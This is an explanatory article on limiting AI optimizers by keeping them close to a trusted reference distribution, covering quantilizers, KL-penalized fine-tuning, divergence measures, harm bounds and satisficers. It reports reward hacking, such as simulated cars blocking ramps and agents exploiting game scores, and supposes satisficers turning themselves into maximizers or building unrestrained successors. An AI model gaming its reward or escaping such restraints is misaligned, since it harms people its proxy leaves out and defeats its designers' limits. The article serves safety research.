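# Staying close to a reference distribution as a safety strategy for AI

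## What does it mean to keep an optimizer close to a reference?

Staying close to a reference is a family of methods for limiting an AI system when its designers can't specify its goal exactly. The designers give the system a score to increase, but restrict how far its behaviour may move from a reference they choose. The reference is a probability distribution over the system's possible actions or outputs. It is usually ordinary human behaviour, or a model that predicts such behaviour, and the designers trust it more than they trust the score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), counts limits on drift from a trusted reference among the central defences against systems that exploit flaws in their scores. Even if the reference rarely does harm, it is not obvious how rarely a system kept close to it will do harm.

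### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that the reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else that is hard to measure. In practice, designers use a proxy reward, a measurable score that approximates what they want. The true reward reflects everything they want. The hidden cost of an action is the harm it does that the proxy reward leaves out.

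Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars travel among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles. Researchers can specify this reward and check against it in a simulator, though they could not do so on real roads. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the autonomous cars follow a standard model of human driving. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely and the average rose, while the vehicles on the ramps stood still indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the human-like policy to about −57,380. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a designer could not have learned from ordinary traffic that average speed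 was a bad proxy.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, after a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. In its original form, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote, the law holds that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". They separate four mechanisms behind it:

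- In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, and selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. No choice of proxy avoids this unless the proxy is exact.
- In the extremal kind, optimization pushes the world into a region where the relationship differs from the one people observed, much as a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- In the causal kind, the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal.
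- In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy.

Anchoring to a reference is mainly a response to extremal failures, and the blocked ramps are at least partly one of those.

Optimizing a proxy often helps for a while. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the true reward is expected to improve until its correlation with the proxy breaks down, and then to get worse. Whether it gets worse at all can depend on how common extreme errors in the proxy are compared with extreme values of the goal, according to earlier formal work that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reviews. Moderate optimization can therefore help, if it stops in time. Watching the proxy will not show when to stop, because the true reward may start to fall while the proxy is still rising, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes.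 Limiting the distance from a reference is a way to stop without measuring the true reward.

### The parts of an anchoring proposal

A full proposal of this type has four parts: a reference, a proxy reward, a measure of distance between probability distributions, and a limit on that distance. The main designs differ in their choices for these parts, and some omit one.

A quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor, samples at random from the top fraction q of the reference, ranked by proxy reward. It stays close to the reference in the sense that it is never more than 1/q times as likely as the reference to take a given action. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the design, suggests that the reference could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. At q = 1 a quantilizer imitates the reference, and as q shrinks towards zero it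 becomes an optimizer over everything the reference might do (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

Developers use KL-penalized fine-tuning to train language models. The reference is the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and the proxy is often a learned model of human preferences. The method reduces the reward in proportion to the fine-tuned model's KL divergence (defined below) from the reference.

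Mild optimization is a looser idea. Taylor et al. (2016) use the term for any way of making a system "not try so hard", and some of their examples, such as halting a search early, involve no reference. Imitation, by contrast, drops the proxy reward and aims for a distance of zero from the reference.

The limit on divergence from the reference can be a penalty, as in most language-model training, or a hard cap. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) first tried a penalty with a fixed weight and had trouble tuning it. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They switched to a KL budget, which caps the total divergence over an episode.

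It also matters what things the distance compares. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* contrasts a KL penalty with an edit budget, a cap on how much of a model's prompt an automatic optimizer may rewrite. Both discourage large changes, but the edit budget restricts text, so one still has to test how much a given edit changes the model's behaviour. The measures that follow all compare distributions of behaviour.

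### Four measures of distance

P(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the reference takes it. In this example, the only two actions are blocking the ramp and driving on. The reference blocks the ramp 1% of the time, which is far too often for real drivers but keeps the arithmetic simple. The policy blocks it 10% of the time, as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would if blocking earned the higher proxy reward. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives formulas for all four measures.

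The **largest ratio** is the greatest factor by which the policy makes any action likelier:

max P(a)/Q(a) = 0.10/0.01 = 10.

A ratio bound caps how many times more likely an action can be under the optimizer than under the reference. With a bound of 10, if the reference takes an action 1% of the time, the optimizer can take it at most 10% of the time.

**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, taken over the actions the policy itself chooses:

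KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)) = 0.10 ln 10 + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.144.

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats. Cohen and colleagues interpret it in terms of an observer who doesn't know whether the policy or the reference is choosing the actions. If the policy is choosing them, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for the policy that the observer should expect to collect.

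**χ² divergence** (chi-squared divergence) squares the difference between the two probabilities and divides by the reference's:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(a) − Q(a))²/Q(a) = 0.0081/0.01 + 0.0081/0.99 ≈ 0.818.

The χ² divergence of a policy P from a reference Q is the average of the ratio P(a)/Q(a) over the policy's actions, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio instead. Because χ² divides by Q(a), it gives a lot of weight to actions that the reference seldom takes.

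**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)| = ½ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Some authors, including van Erven and Harremoës, omit the factor of one half from the formula and would report 0.18 instead of 0.09.

The same change in behaviour therefore measures 10, 0.144, 0.818 or 0.09, depending on the measure, so a statement that a system stays "within 0.1" of its reference means little unless the measure is specified. Total variation stays small even when a rare act becomes ten times as common, which suggests that the choice of measure will matter for rare harms.

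### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In the example, KL(policy‖reference) is 0.144 nats and KL(reference‖policy) is 0.071 nats. The gap can be infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an action that the other sometimes takes.

| Reference blocks the ramp | Policy blocks the ramp | KL(policy‖reference) | KL(reference‖policy) |
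|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0% | 10% | infinite | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.010 | infinite |

KL(policy‖reference), called reverse KL in machine learning, penalizes a policy for doing what the reference almost never does. It is infinite for a policy that introduces a new kind of harm and small for one that gives up an old harm. KL(reference‖policy), or forward KL, penalizes a policy for failing to cover what the reference does. This makes it a perverse safety limit in this example, because it is only 0.105 nats for the policy that adds the new harm but infinite for one that drops the reference's one harmful behavior.

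Researchers often choose between forward and reverse KL for reasons unrelated to safety. Estimating forward KL requires samples from the reference, while estimating reverse KL requires samples from the policy, which training usually produces anyway. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses forward KL because its training data are collected once from a fixed reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better when training a small language model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than the task needed. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that an objective with a forward KL penalty splits into a reward term and a term for imitating the reference's behaviour. When a system is described as "KL-regularized", it is therefore worth checking which direction it uses and why.

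### What the reference has to be like

None of these limits helps if the reference is itself dangerous. The assumption beneath the whole strategy is that hidden costs are small on average under the reference. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the hidden cost of action a, the requirement is that

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ k

for some small number k. Nobody needs to know what c is. Carey puts nearly the same condition in terms of teaching: people may leave things out of the reward they write, but then their demonstrations have to show those things adequately. On the reading in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, the reference marks out the domain in which the proxy is well-behaved, for example the choices that people make.

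The requirement concerns probability multiplied by severity. An act with a probability of one in a hundred and a harm of 1 adds 0.01 to the average harm, and so does an act with a probability of one in a hundred million and a harm of one million. Someone observing ordinary behaviour could confirm that the first act is tolerable, but would almost certainly never see an example of the second.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead assume that proxy and true reward correlate over the situations and actions the reference produces. The reference need not be harmless, because subtracting a constant from the true reward of every action would make the reference worse without changing the correlation. They therefore say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*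 (2026) keeps that definition and trains against the worst true reward compatible with an assumed correlation. Under either assumption, the proxy may be very wrong about actions the reference almost never takes, and the limit on distance is meant to keep the optimizer away from them.

A harmless reference is easy to find if it doesn't have to be useful. Taylor et al. see the main difficulty with quantilizers as finding a reference that is both. A random draw from it has to be safe, and a random draw from its best 1% has to be likely to solve the task. Human behaviour may meet both conditions for a task that people already do fairly well, but it is hard to see what would meet them for a task that nobody has managed.

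The behaviour people trust also differs from the distribution a computer can use. The trusted policy is the behaviour itself, such as that of careful drivers. Cohen and colleagues require trust only in a narrow sense, that these people avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. The reference is often a model trained to predict them. This training makes KL(trusted‖reference) small, but that is the forward direction, which has the weakness shown in the table. Suppose careful drivers never block a ramp and the model gives blocking a probability of 1%. KL(trusted‖reference) is then only 0.010 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the reference but infinite divergence from the drivers. If it raises the probability of blocking from 1% to 10%, its divergence from the reference increases by 0.144 nats.

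More data narrows this gap only slowly for rare acts. In one of Carey's experiments, the quantilizers learned from 380 recorded games of video pinball. If human players did something in one game in a thousand, the chance that it never appeared in those 380 games would be about two in three.

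## How much harm can a quantilizer do in a single decision?

In the paper that introduced quantilizers, Taylor proved an exact limit on the expected harm from a single decision. The proof assumes that the quantilizer samples from the reference distribution itself, not from an imperfect model of it.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and keeps those at the top, going down the list until their probabilities under the reference add up to q. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in the same proportions as the reference, so each one's reference probability is divided by q. If the last action kept would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits counts.

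Suppose the owners of a factory ask an AI system to cut the electricity bill. The reference is what human managers would do given the same request. The proxy reward is the money saved, and the hidden cost is the damage an action does, both in thousands of dollars. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | Reference | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the safety systems | 100 | 500 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
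| Refit the heating controls | 50 | 0 | 2% | 20% | 90% |
| Renegotiate the tariff | 40 | 0 | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Move heavy work to the night shift | 30 | 5 | 8% | 39% | 0% |
| Replace old lamps | 20 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Lower the thermostat | 15 | 1 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn machines off at weekends | 10 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Put up reminder notices | 5 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Order an energy audit | 2 | 0 | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
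| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

At q = 0.1, the top three actions use up 6.1 of the 10 percentage points. Night work fills the other 3.9, so its probability rises from 8% to 39% and not to 80%. The averages come out as follows:

| Policy | Proxy reward | Hidden cost | Proxy reward minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (q = 1) | 12.7 | 1.05 | 11.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 38.7 | 6.95 | 31.8 |
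| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 500 | −400 |

The quantilizer does not account for the hidden costs. At q = 0.1 it still does much better than the managers, but at q = 0.01 it does worse, because it disconnects the safety systems one time in ten.

A developer could build something like a quantilizer with a language model as the reference. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction to the design, suggests sampling many outputs, scoring them with a reward model to estimate the cut-off for the top fraction q, and then sampling again until an output clears the cut-off. This takes about 1/q samples per decision, which is practical at q = 0.1 but not at q = one in a billion. Best-of-N is a simpler approximation.

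### The limit on expected harm

As before, P(a) is the probability of an action under the policy and Q(a) its probability under the reference. For every action, a quantilizer satisfies

P(a) ≤ Q(a)/q.

For each action above the cut-off, P(a) equals the action's reference probability divided by q, and for each action below it, P(a) is zero. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is never more than its own reference probability divided by q.

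Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of each action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes in its announcement of Taylor's paper that this is at most 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If human managers would cause a certain accident once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer would cause it at most once in 100,000.

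The proof assumes only that c is never negative. But the bound is useful only if the accident is much rarer than q under the reference distribution. If managers cause the accident 1% of the time, the bound allows a 0.01-quantilizer to cause it every time.

In the factory example, the bound is 10.5 at q = 0.1, and the actual value is 6.95. They would be equal only if all of the hidden cost came from actions whose probability rose by the full factor of ten.

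### Why no other policy earns more under the same limit

Many policies, including the reference itself, have an expected cost at most 1/q times the reference's for every non-negative cost function. Taylor's second result is that none of them has a higher expected proxy reward than the q-quantilizer.

To prove this, suppose a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does. If that action is the only one with a nonzero cost, the policy's expected cost is more than 1/q times the reference's, which breaks the limit. So any policy that respects the limit for all cost functions must keep every action's probability at or below Q(a)/q.

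A policy has a total probability of 1 to distribute, and it can give each action a at most Q(a)/q. The quantilizer gives the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until no probability is left. This maximizes expected proxy reward, because any other policy leaves some higher-ranked action below its cap while giving probability to a lower-ranked one. Moving probability from the lower-ranked action to the higher-ranked one would raise the expected proxy reward, or leave it the same if the two are tied.

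The commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, more so than the general idea of staying near a safe policy. Designers can use it to decide what to do when they can specify a safe policy but know nothing about the hidden cost except its sign.

It also answers a question another reader raises there, about whether sampling from between the 85th and 95th percentiles would be safer than sampling from the top tenth. Both slices have a width of 0.1, so the guarantee is the same, and the lower slice gives a lower average proxy reward. In the factory, the lower slice would reduce the average hidden cost from 6.95 to 4 and the average proxy reward from 38.7 to 30.2. Cutting off the very top could still be sensible for designers who have reason to think that the harm is concentrated there, but the theorem doesn't assume any such knowledge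 of the cost function.

The study of risk uses the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it equivalently as the expected return under the worst reweighting of outcomes that raises no outcome's probability density by a factor of more than 1/α. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives this worst reweighting, which multiplies the density of the worst tail by 1/α and of everything else by zero. A quantilizer applies the same reweighting to the best tail instead.

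This connection gives a somewhat tighter limit on harm. Under a ratio bound of 1/q, a policy's expected cost can't exceed the average cost of the most harmful fraction q of the reference distribution. For the factory at q = 0.1, this limit is about 9.2, compared with 10.5 from the simpler bound. But calculating it requires knowing how hidden cost is distributed under the reference, which designers usually don't know.

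### A game against an adversary

The two theorems also describe the designer's best strategy in a game against an adversary. The designer chooses a policy, and the adversary sees it before assigning a hidden cost to every action. No cost may be negative, and the average cost under the reference may not exceed k. The designer's score is the policy's expected proxy reward minus its expected hidden cost.

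The adversary's best reply is to put the entire cost on the action whose probability rose by the largest factor. If that factor is 1/q, the designer loses k/q. The designer's guaranteed score is then

Σ P(a) u(a) − k/q,

where u(a) is the proxy reward. For any given q, the quantilizer makes this as large as possible, so the designer only has to choose q.

In the factory k is 1.05. The guaranteed score is 11.6 for imitation, 28.2 at q = 0.1 and −50 at q = 0.01. It peaks at 28.7 when q = 0.141, where the shortlist is exactly the top four actions. Shrinking the shortlist helps only while the dropped actions have a lower proxy reward than the current guaranteed score. If all ten actions saved about the same amount, selection would gain nothing and q = 1 would be best. If the guarantee were negative for every q, it would be better to do nothing.

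The adversary is a worst-case assumption, not a claim that nature is hostile. But optimization can act a little like an adversary, because a search for high scores also finds actions whose scores are higher than they should be.

Random choice protects the designer here. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, shows the same effect for an agent whose reward signal is false in some states. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but five of these readings are false and the true reward in those five states is zero. A maximizer may settle in one of the five and get nothing. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there gets at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average. The bound can be much weaker where an agent can't collect reward by staying put, because it then spends much of its time travelling between good states.

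### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

Taylor's bound assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out is harmful or neutral. Carey drops this assumption and lets the hidden reward h(a) of an action a be positive or negative, with an average of at least −k under the reference distribution. The best policy then depends on whether h has an upper limit, a lower limit or neither.

If h can never exceed some number b, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee. The quantity b − h(a) is never negative, so the earlier proof applies to it, and the quantilizer's expected hidden reward is at least

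−k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1, b = 1 and q = 0.1, this is −10 − 9 = −19. Taylor's setting is the case b = 0, where the second term disappears. That term accounts for the possibility that the reference's good hidden effects were offsetting its bad ones and that the quantilizer stops producing the good ones.

The guarantees change if no action can have a hidden loss greater than b but hidden gains have no limit. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least the highest proxy reward minus b, and an imitator at least the reference's average proxy reward minus k. Carey proves that no policy has a better guarantee than the better of these two. Any other policy is a mixture of the reference and something else. An adversary can assign the full loss b to the something else and offset it with hidden benefits on actions the policy neglects. The policy's guarantee is then at best a weighted average of the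 maximizer's and the imitator's, which can't exceed the better of the two.

If the hidden reward has no upper or lower limit, exact imitation is the only policy with any guarantee. Suppose the reference picks each of two actions half the time, while the policy picks them 51% and 49% of the time. If the hidden reward is −M for the action the policy picks more often and +M for the other, the reference breaks even on average but the policy loses 0.02M. The adversary can make this loss arbitrarily large by increasing M.

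### Butterfly effects

Ordinary life could resemble this last case, even if it may sound artificial. A manager who leaves for work a minute later may change who meets whom and, in time, very large events, for better or worse. Perhaps most ordinary actions have enormous hidden effects like these, which roughly cancel on average. According to MIRI's announcement, one weakness Taylor found is that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

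Averaging harms together with benefits can understate how much harm a quantilizer could do. Suppose half of all ordinary actions turn out 1,000 units better than doing nothing and half turn out 1,000 units worse. The reference's average hidden reward is zero, but its average hidden harm, counting the good half as zero, is 500. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could pick only from the bad half, and then no benefits would offset the harms.

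This happens only if the proxy reward favours the bad half, though. If an action's butterfly effects are unrelated to how much money it saves, they cancel out among the top tenth of actions about as well as among all actions. So the objection invalidates the guarantee without showing that harm is likely. It is strongest when harm is plausibly linked to a high proxy reward, for example when an action scores well because it takes something from people whom the proxy leaves out.

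The guarantee is more reliable for narrow tasks. Doing somewhat better than people should be enough, the designers should be able to put everything important into either the proxy or the reference, and people's ordinary conduct should not bring large unnoticed benefits that the system might drop. Cutting a factory's electricity bill might meet these conditions, but running a country would not.

### Why a bonus for likely actions is not enough

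It might seem simpler to choose the one action that maximizes

u(a) + λ ln Q(a),

where the second term is a bonus for actions the reference finds likely and λ sets its weight. This looks like a compromise between optimizing and imitating, but it lacks the quantilizer's bound. The policy takes its chosen action with probability 1, so that action becomes 1/Q(a) times as likely as under the reference.

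With λ = 10, the system in the factory example disconnects the safety systems, since 100 + 10 ln 0.001 ≈ 31 is the highest score. With λ = 20, it moves work to the night shift, which becomes 12.5 times as likely as under the reference. A larger λ helps when there are ten actions, but the problem gets worse as the number of actions grows. If each action is divided into a million slightly different versions with equal probability, every version's bonus falls by the same amount, so the system chooses a version of the same action as before. But the ratio of that version's new probability to its reference probability is a million times larger, and an adversary could put all of the hidden harm on that version. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, each one has probability zero under the reference, so there is no bound on the harm.

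Carey draws this conclusion for every method that chooses a single action by a weighted sum of optimization and imitation. In practice, nearly identical actions usually do nearly identical harm, so the worst case is less of a threat than the mathematics allows. A quantilizer's limit on harm doesn't depend on that similarity. The KL penalty in language-model training applies to a whole distribution of outputs and normally leaves some randomness, so Carey's argument doesn't carry over to it directly.

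### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that a maximizer could exploit.

| Task | Human recordings | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | To stay on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | To lean forward and fall over |
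| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for a bumper trick | To trap the ball between two bumpers |

Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to copy only the top fraction q of the human recordings, ranked by proxy reward, while the imitator learned to copy all of them. Carey describes the method with values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

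The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks, since the maximizer got a high proxy reward but a low true reward. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Hopper quantilizers with larger values of q did about as well as imitation, and the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse.

The pattern is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the theorems. The quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because that is the only task where hidden reward has an upper limit (the penalty can't fall below zero). It has no guarantee in Hopper, but people in the Hopper recordings who leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so the top 1% of runs by lean were better runs.

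Sample size probably matters too. One percent of the Hopper recordings is about 38 runs, while one percent of the pinball games is about four, which is very little to train a network on. In pinball, the quantilizers' proxy reward didn't rise consistently as q fell, so they can't have been close to the theorem's ideal quantilizer. Carey names two general sources of such error. The agents learn from samples of the reference instead of the reference itself, and the trained network only approximates the top fraction.

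The experiments are decent evidence that copying good human runs is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but weak evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation. They hardly test the bound, because the pinball agents were so far from ideal.

### The choice of reference and of q

Even a safe reference can make the agent useless. If the reference for a humanoid robot is random motor commands, nearly all of them leave it twitching on the floor, and q would have to be extremely small before the robot made a cup of coffee. If the reference is instead people steering the robot by remote control, and they make coffee half the time, then q = 0.25 is enough for the robot to succeed every time, as long as the proxy scores successes above failures.

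The reference distribution also needs some variety. A very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty. The top tenth of that distribution would consist almost entirely of the same action, so the quantilizer would just imitate the person. Modelling many people, or asking people to vary their choices deliberately, would give the quantilizer different actions to select from.

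The candidates come from the reference distribution, so an optimizer can't fill the shortlist with thousands of variants of a dangerous plan. MIRI similarly argues that an agent that only has to reach a good enough score might delegate to a maximizer it builds, but a quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely would.

Choosing q is harder, because the best value depends on hidden harms. If q is too large, the agent is mediocre, and if it is too small, the shortlist may contain little except exploits. According to results reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), how far q can shrink before selection does harm depends on how common extreme proxy errors are compared with extreme values of the goal. Designers would need to know how often the proxy is badly wrong in rare cases, where they have the least data. With some proxies no value of q helps, because the only way to score highly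 is to do harm.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with few bits of choice?

Choosing the best of 2ⁿ options takes n bits of information. One objection to quantilizers is that a q-quantilizer is in effect a maximizer that may use only log₂(1/q) bits to specify its strategy, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. Researchers had already considered making a powerful AI safe by restricting its output, and had largely given up on the idea. According to this objection, they should give up on quantilizing too if it is the same thing.

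The argument for the equivalence takes random strategies as the reference distribution. If a strategy takes n bits to describe, roughly one random strategy in 2ⁿ will carry it out, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ does at least about as well as the best n-bit strategy. In the other direction, a fixed, numbered list of random strategies almost certainly includes one from the top 1/2ⁿ within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. A maximizer can specify that strategy by its number, which takes only about n bits. Each agent can therefore match the other, to within a constant number of bits.

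This seems roughly right as mathematics, but the possible harm depends on what the bits select from. A few bits that pick a computer program could start something terrible, whereas with a human reference they pick one of ten things that a person might have done anyway. The remote-controlled robot with q = 0.25 is equivalent to an imitator of people plus two bits of optimization, and it is hard to see how those two bits could do much damage if the people are careful.

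*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also supports limiting a powerful optimizer in this way. It sets out conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable maximizer to catastrophe. Avoiding this by improving the objective would take an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. In the paper's example, an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid would struggle to get a single change accepted if it acted at random, let alone cause a blackout. The paper proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The value of q is one such limit, though the theorem does not show how to find the right amount for a real system.

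Each additional bit of selection halves q and so doubles the harm that the bound allows. Selecting a plan that people would come up with once in a thousand attempts takes about ten bits, and the bound is then about 1,000 times the reference's expected harm. For a plan that people would come up with once in a billion attempts, selection takes about 30 bits and the bound is about a billion times the reference's expected harm. A quantilizer can safely do what people sometimes manage, but to safely find a solution that people would almost never find, it needs a reference with even lower expected harm.

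## Is it enough to optimize less hard, without a reference?

A quantilizer needs a reference that is both safe and useful, and there may not be one for a task nobody has managed. It would be simpler to build a system that stops once it has done well enough, but it is hard to specify what "well enough" permits.

### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a threshold. If the score is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9, it will accept an option with a 90% chance of making 10.

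The threshold has to apply to the expected score, not just to the score itself. Suppose a system gets a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, and maximizes the expected score. Extra pink cars add nothing, but *Mild optimization*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, points out that the system still prefers a 0.9999 chance of one pink car to a 0.999 chance. It would use all the matter it could reach if that made success slightly more likely. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success can choose one that uses only an ordinary tin of paint.

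But a satisficer can still choose an extreme plan, because extreme plans also meet its threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that one such plan is for the satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximizer. A maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so it can reach any threshold the satisficer can. If the task is complicated and self-modification is easy, rewriting itself is easier than doing the task directly. The satisficer could also build a separate maximizer, which might keep going after the satisficer's threshold was met.

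This shows only that a satisficer would find becoming a maximizer acceptable, not that it would prefer to become one. A commenter on Armstrong's post describes a case where a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its threshold. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show. If Sally loses a coin toss, the prize is 8 paperclips. If Sally wins, the host offers 9, and then 10 if Sally turns down the 9. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected prize is 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, so its expected prize is 9. Before the toss, Sally can therefore reach the threshold only by becoming a maximizer. A satisficer that chose a complete strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9, but it would then be acting as a maximizer would.

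The definition of a satisficer doesn't include a rule for choosing among acceptable options. If a satisficer takes the first one its search finds, its safety depends on the search. A quantilizer uses the reference to choose, so it launches a maximizer at most 1/q times as often as the reference does.

This bound gives little protection if the reference often launches a powerful optimizer itself. Suppose the reference is machine-learning engineers facing a hard problem, and one in twenty of them would train a powerful optimizer to solve it. At q = 0.05, the bound allows the quantilizer to do this every time. It might well do so almost every time, since plans that use a powerful optimizer probably rank near the top.

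### What mild optimization asks for

The Arbital article illustrates mild optimization with an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops. The AI also has to pursue side goals mildly. If its designers tell it to affect the rest of the world as little as possible, a maximizer will try to reduce the measured side effects to the twentieth decimal place. Optimizing that hard makes it more likely to exploit any flaw in the measure. A mild optimizer would stop once the side effects were fairly low.

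The restraint also has to last. An AI might save effort by building a second AI that optimizes without restraint, much as people build machines to do their work. *Mild optimization* argues that the second AI's optimization should count against the first, however little effort it took to build. This is hard to put into a rule, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target. The article calls an agent's way of choosing reflectively stable if the agent wouldn't approve of replacing it with a different one. Satisficing fails this test, since a satisficer approves of both satisficers and maximizers. Quantilizing looks like partial progress, but the article treats stable mildness as an open problem.

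It also raises a worry about quantilizers. Its version of a quantilizer ranks outcomes, and the reference is what would happen if the system did nothing. The ratio bound applies to good events as well as bad ones, so if a good long-term future has a one in a million chance by default, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that to at most one in 10,000, even if the system is able to bring this future about with near certainty.

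This hardly matters for painting cars, but it matters a great deal if the default future is bad. The worry is weaker when the reference is human behaviour given the same task, because people might often choose a plan that leads to a future that would be very unlikely if nobody acted. But the ceiling is just as low for a future that people would almost never bring about even when trying.

### Setting q from the accuracy of the proxy

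Jeremy Gillen's proposal for soft optimization keeps the reference but tries to avoid guessing q. In the factory example, finding the best q required knowing the average hidden cost under the reference. Gillen would instead test how well a learned proxy predicts the true reward in ordinary cases, and let the system optimize only as hard as that accuracy justifies.

The proxy here is a probability distribution. For each policy π, the system learns a density φ over the true value V(π), which lies between 0 and 1. The designers draw test policies from the reference, obtain their true values and calculate the average loss, −ln φ(V(π)). A low loss means that φ gave high density to the right answer. Standard statistics then turn the test result into an upper limit B on the average loss under the reference. The loss can be negative, so Gillen adds a constant C that prevents this. The quantilizer's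 cost bound now applies to the proxy's own error:

E[−ln φ(V(π))] + C ≤ (B + C)/q,

where the average is over the optimizer's policies and 1/q is the largest ratio between the optimizer's probabilities and the reference's. Harder optimization means a smaller q, and so a weaker guarantee that the proxy is still accurate. The last step is to consider every true reward function that satisfies the inequality and choose the distribution over policies that does best under the worst of them. A more accurate proxy then permits a smaller q.

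The proposal needs test cases that come from the reference and people who can judge their true value. Even then, testing reveals little about rare errors. If 10,000 independent tests turn up no serious error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At q = 0.01, that still allows serious errors in 3% of the optimizer's choices. The test may also have to be extremely precise, because value is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If a catastrophe is a million times worse than an ordinary failure, the differences between ordinary policies take up about a millionth of the scale, and the test has to be that accurate. Gillen's demonstrations use toy problems with an invented value of B.

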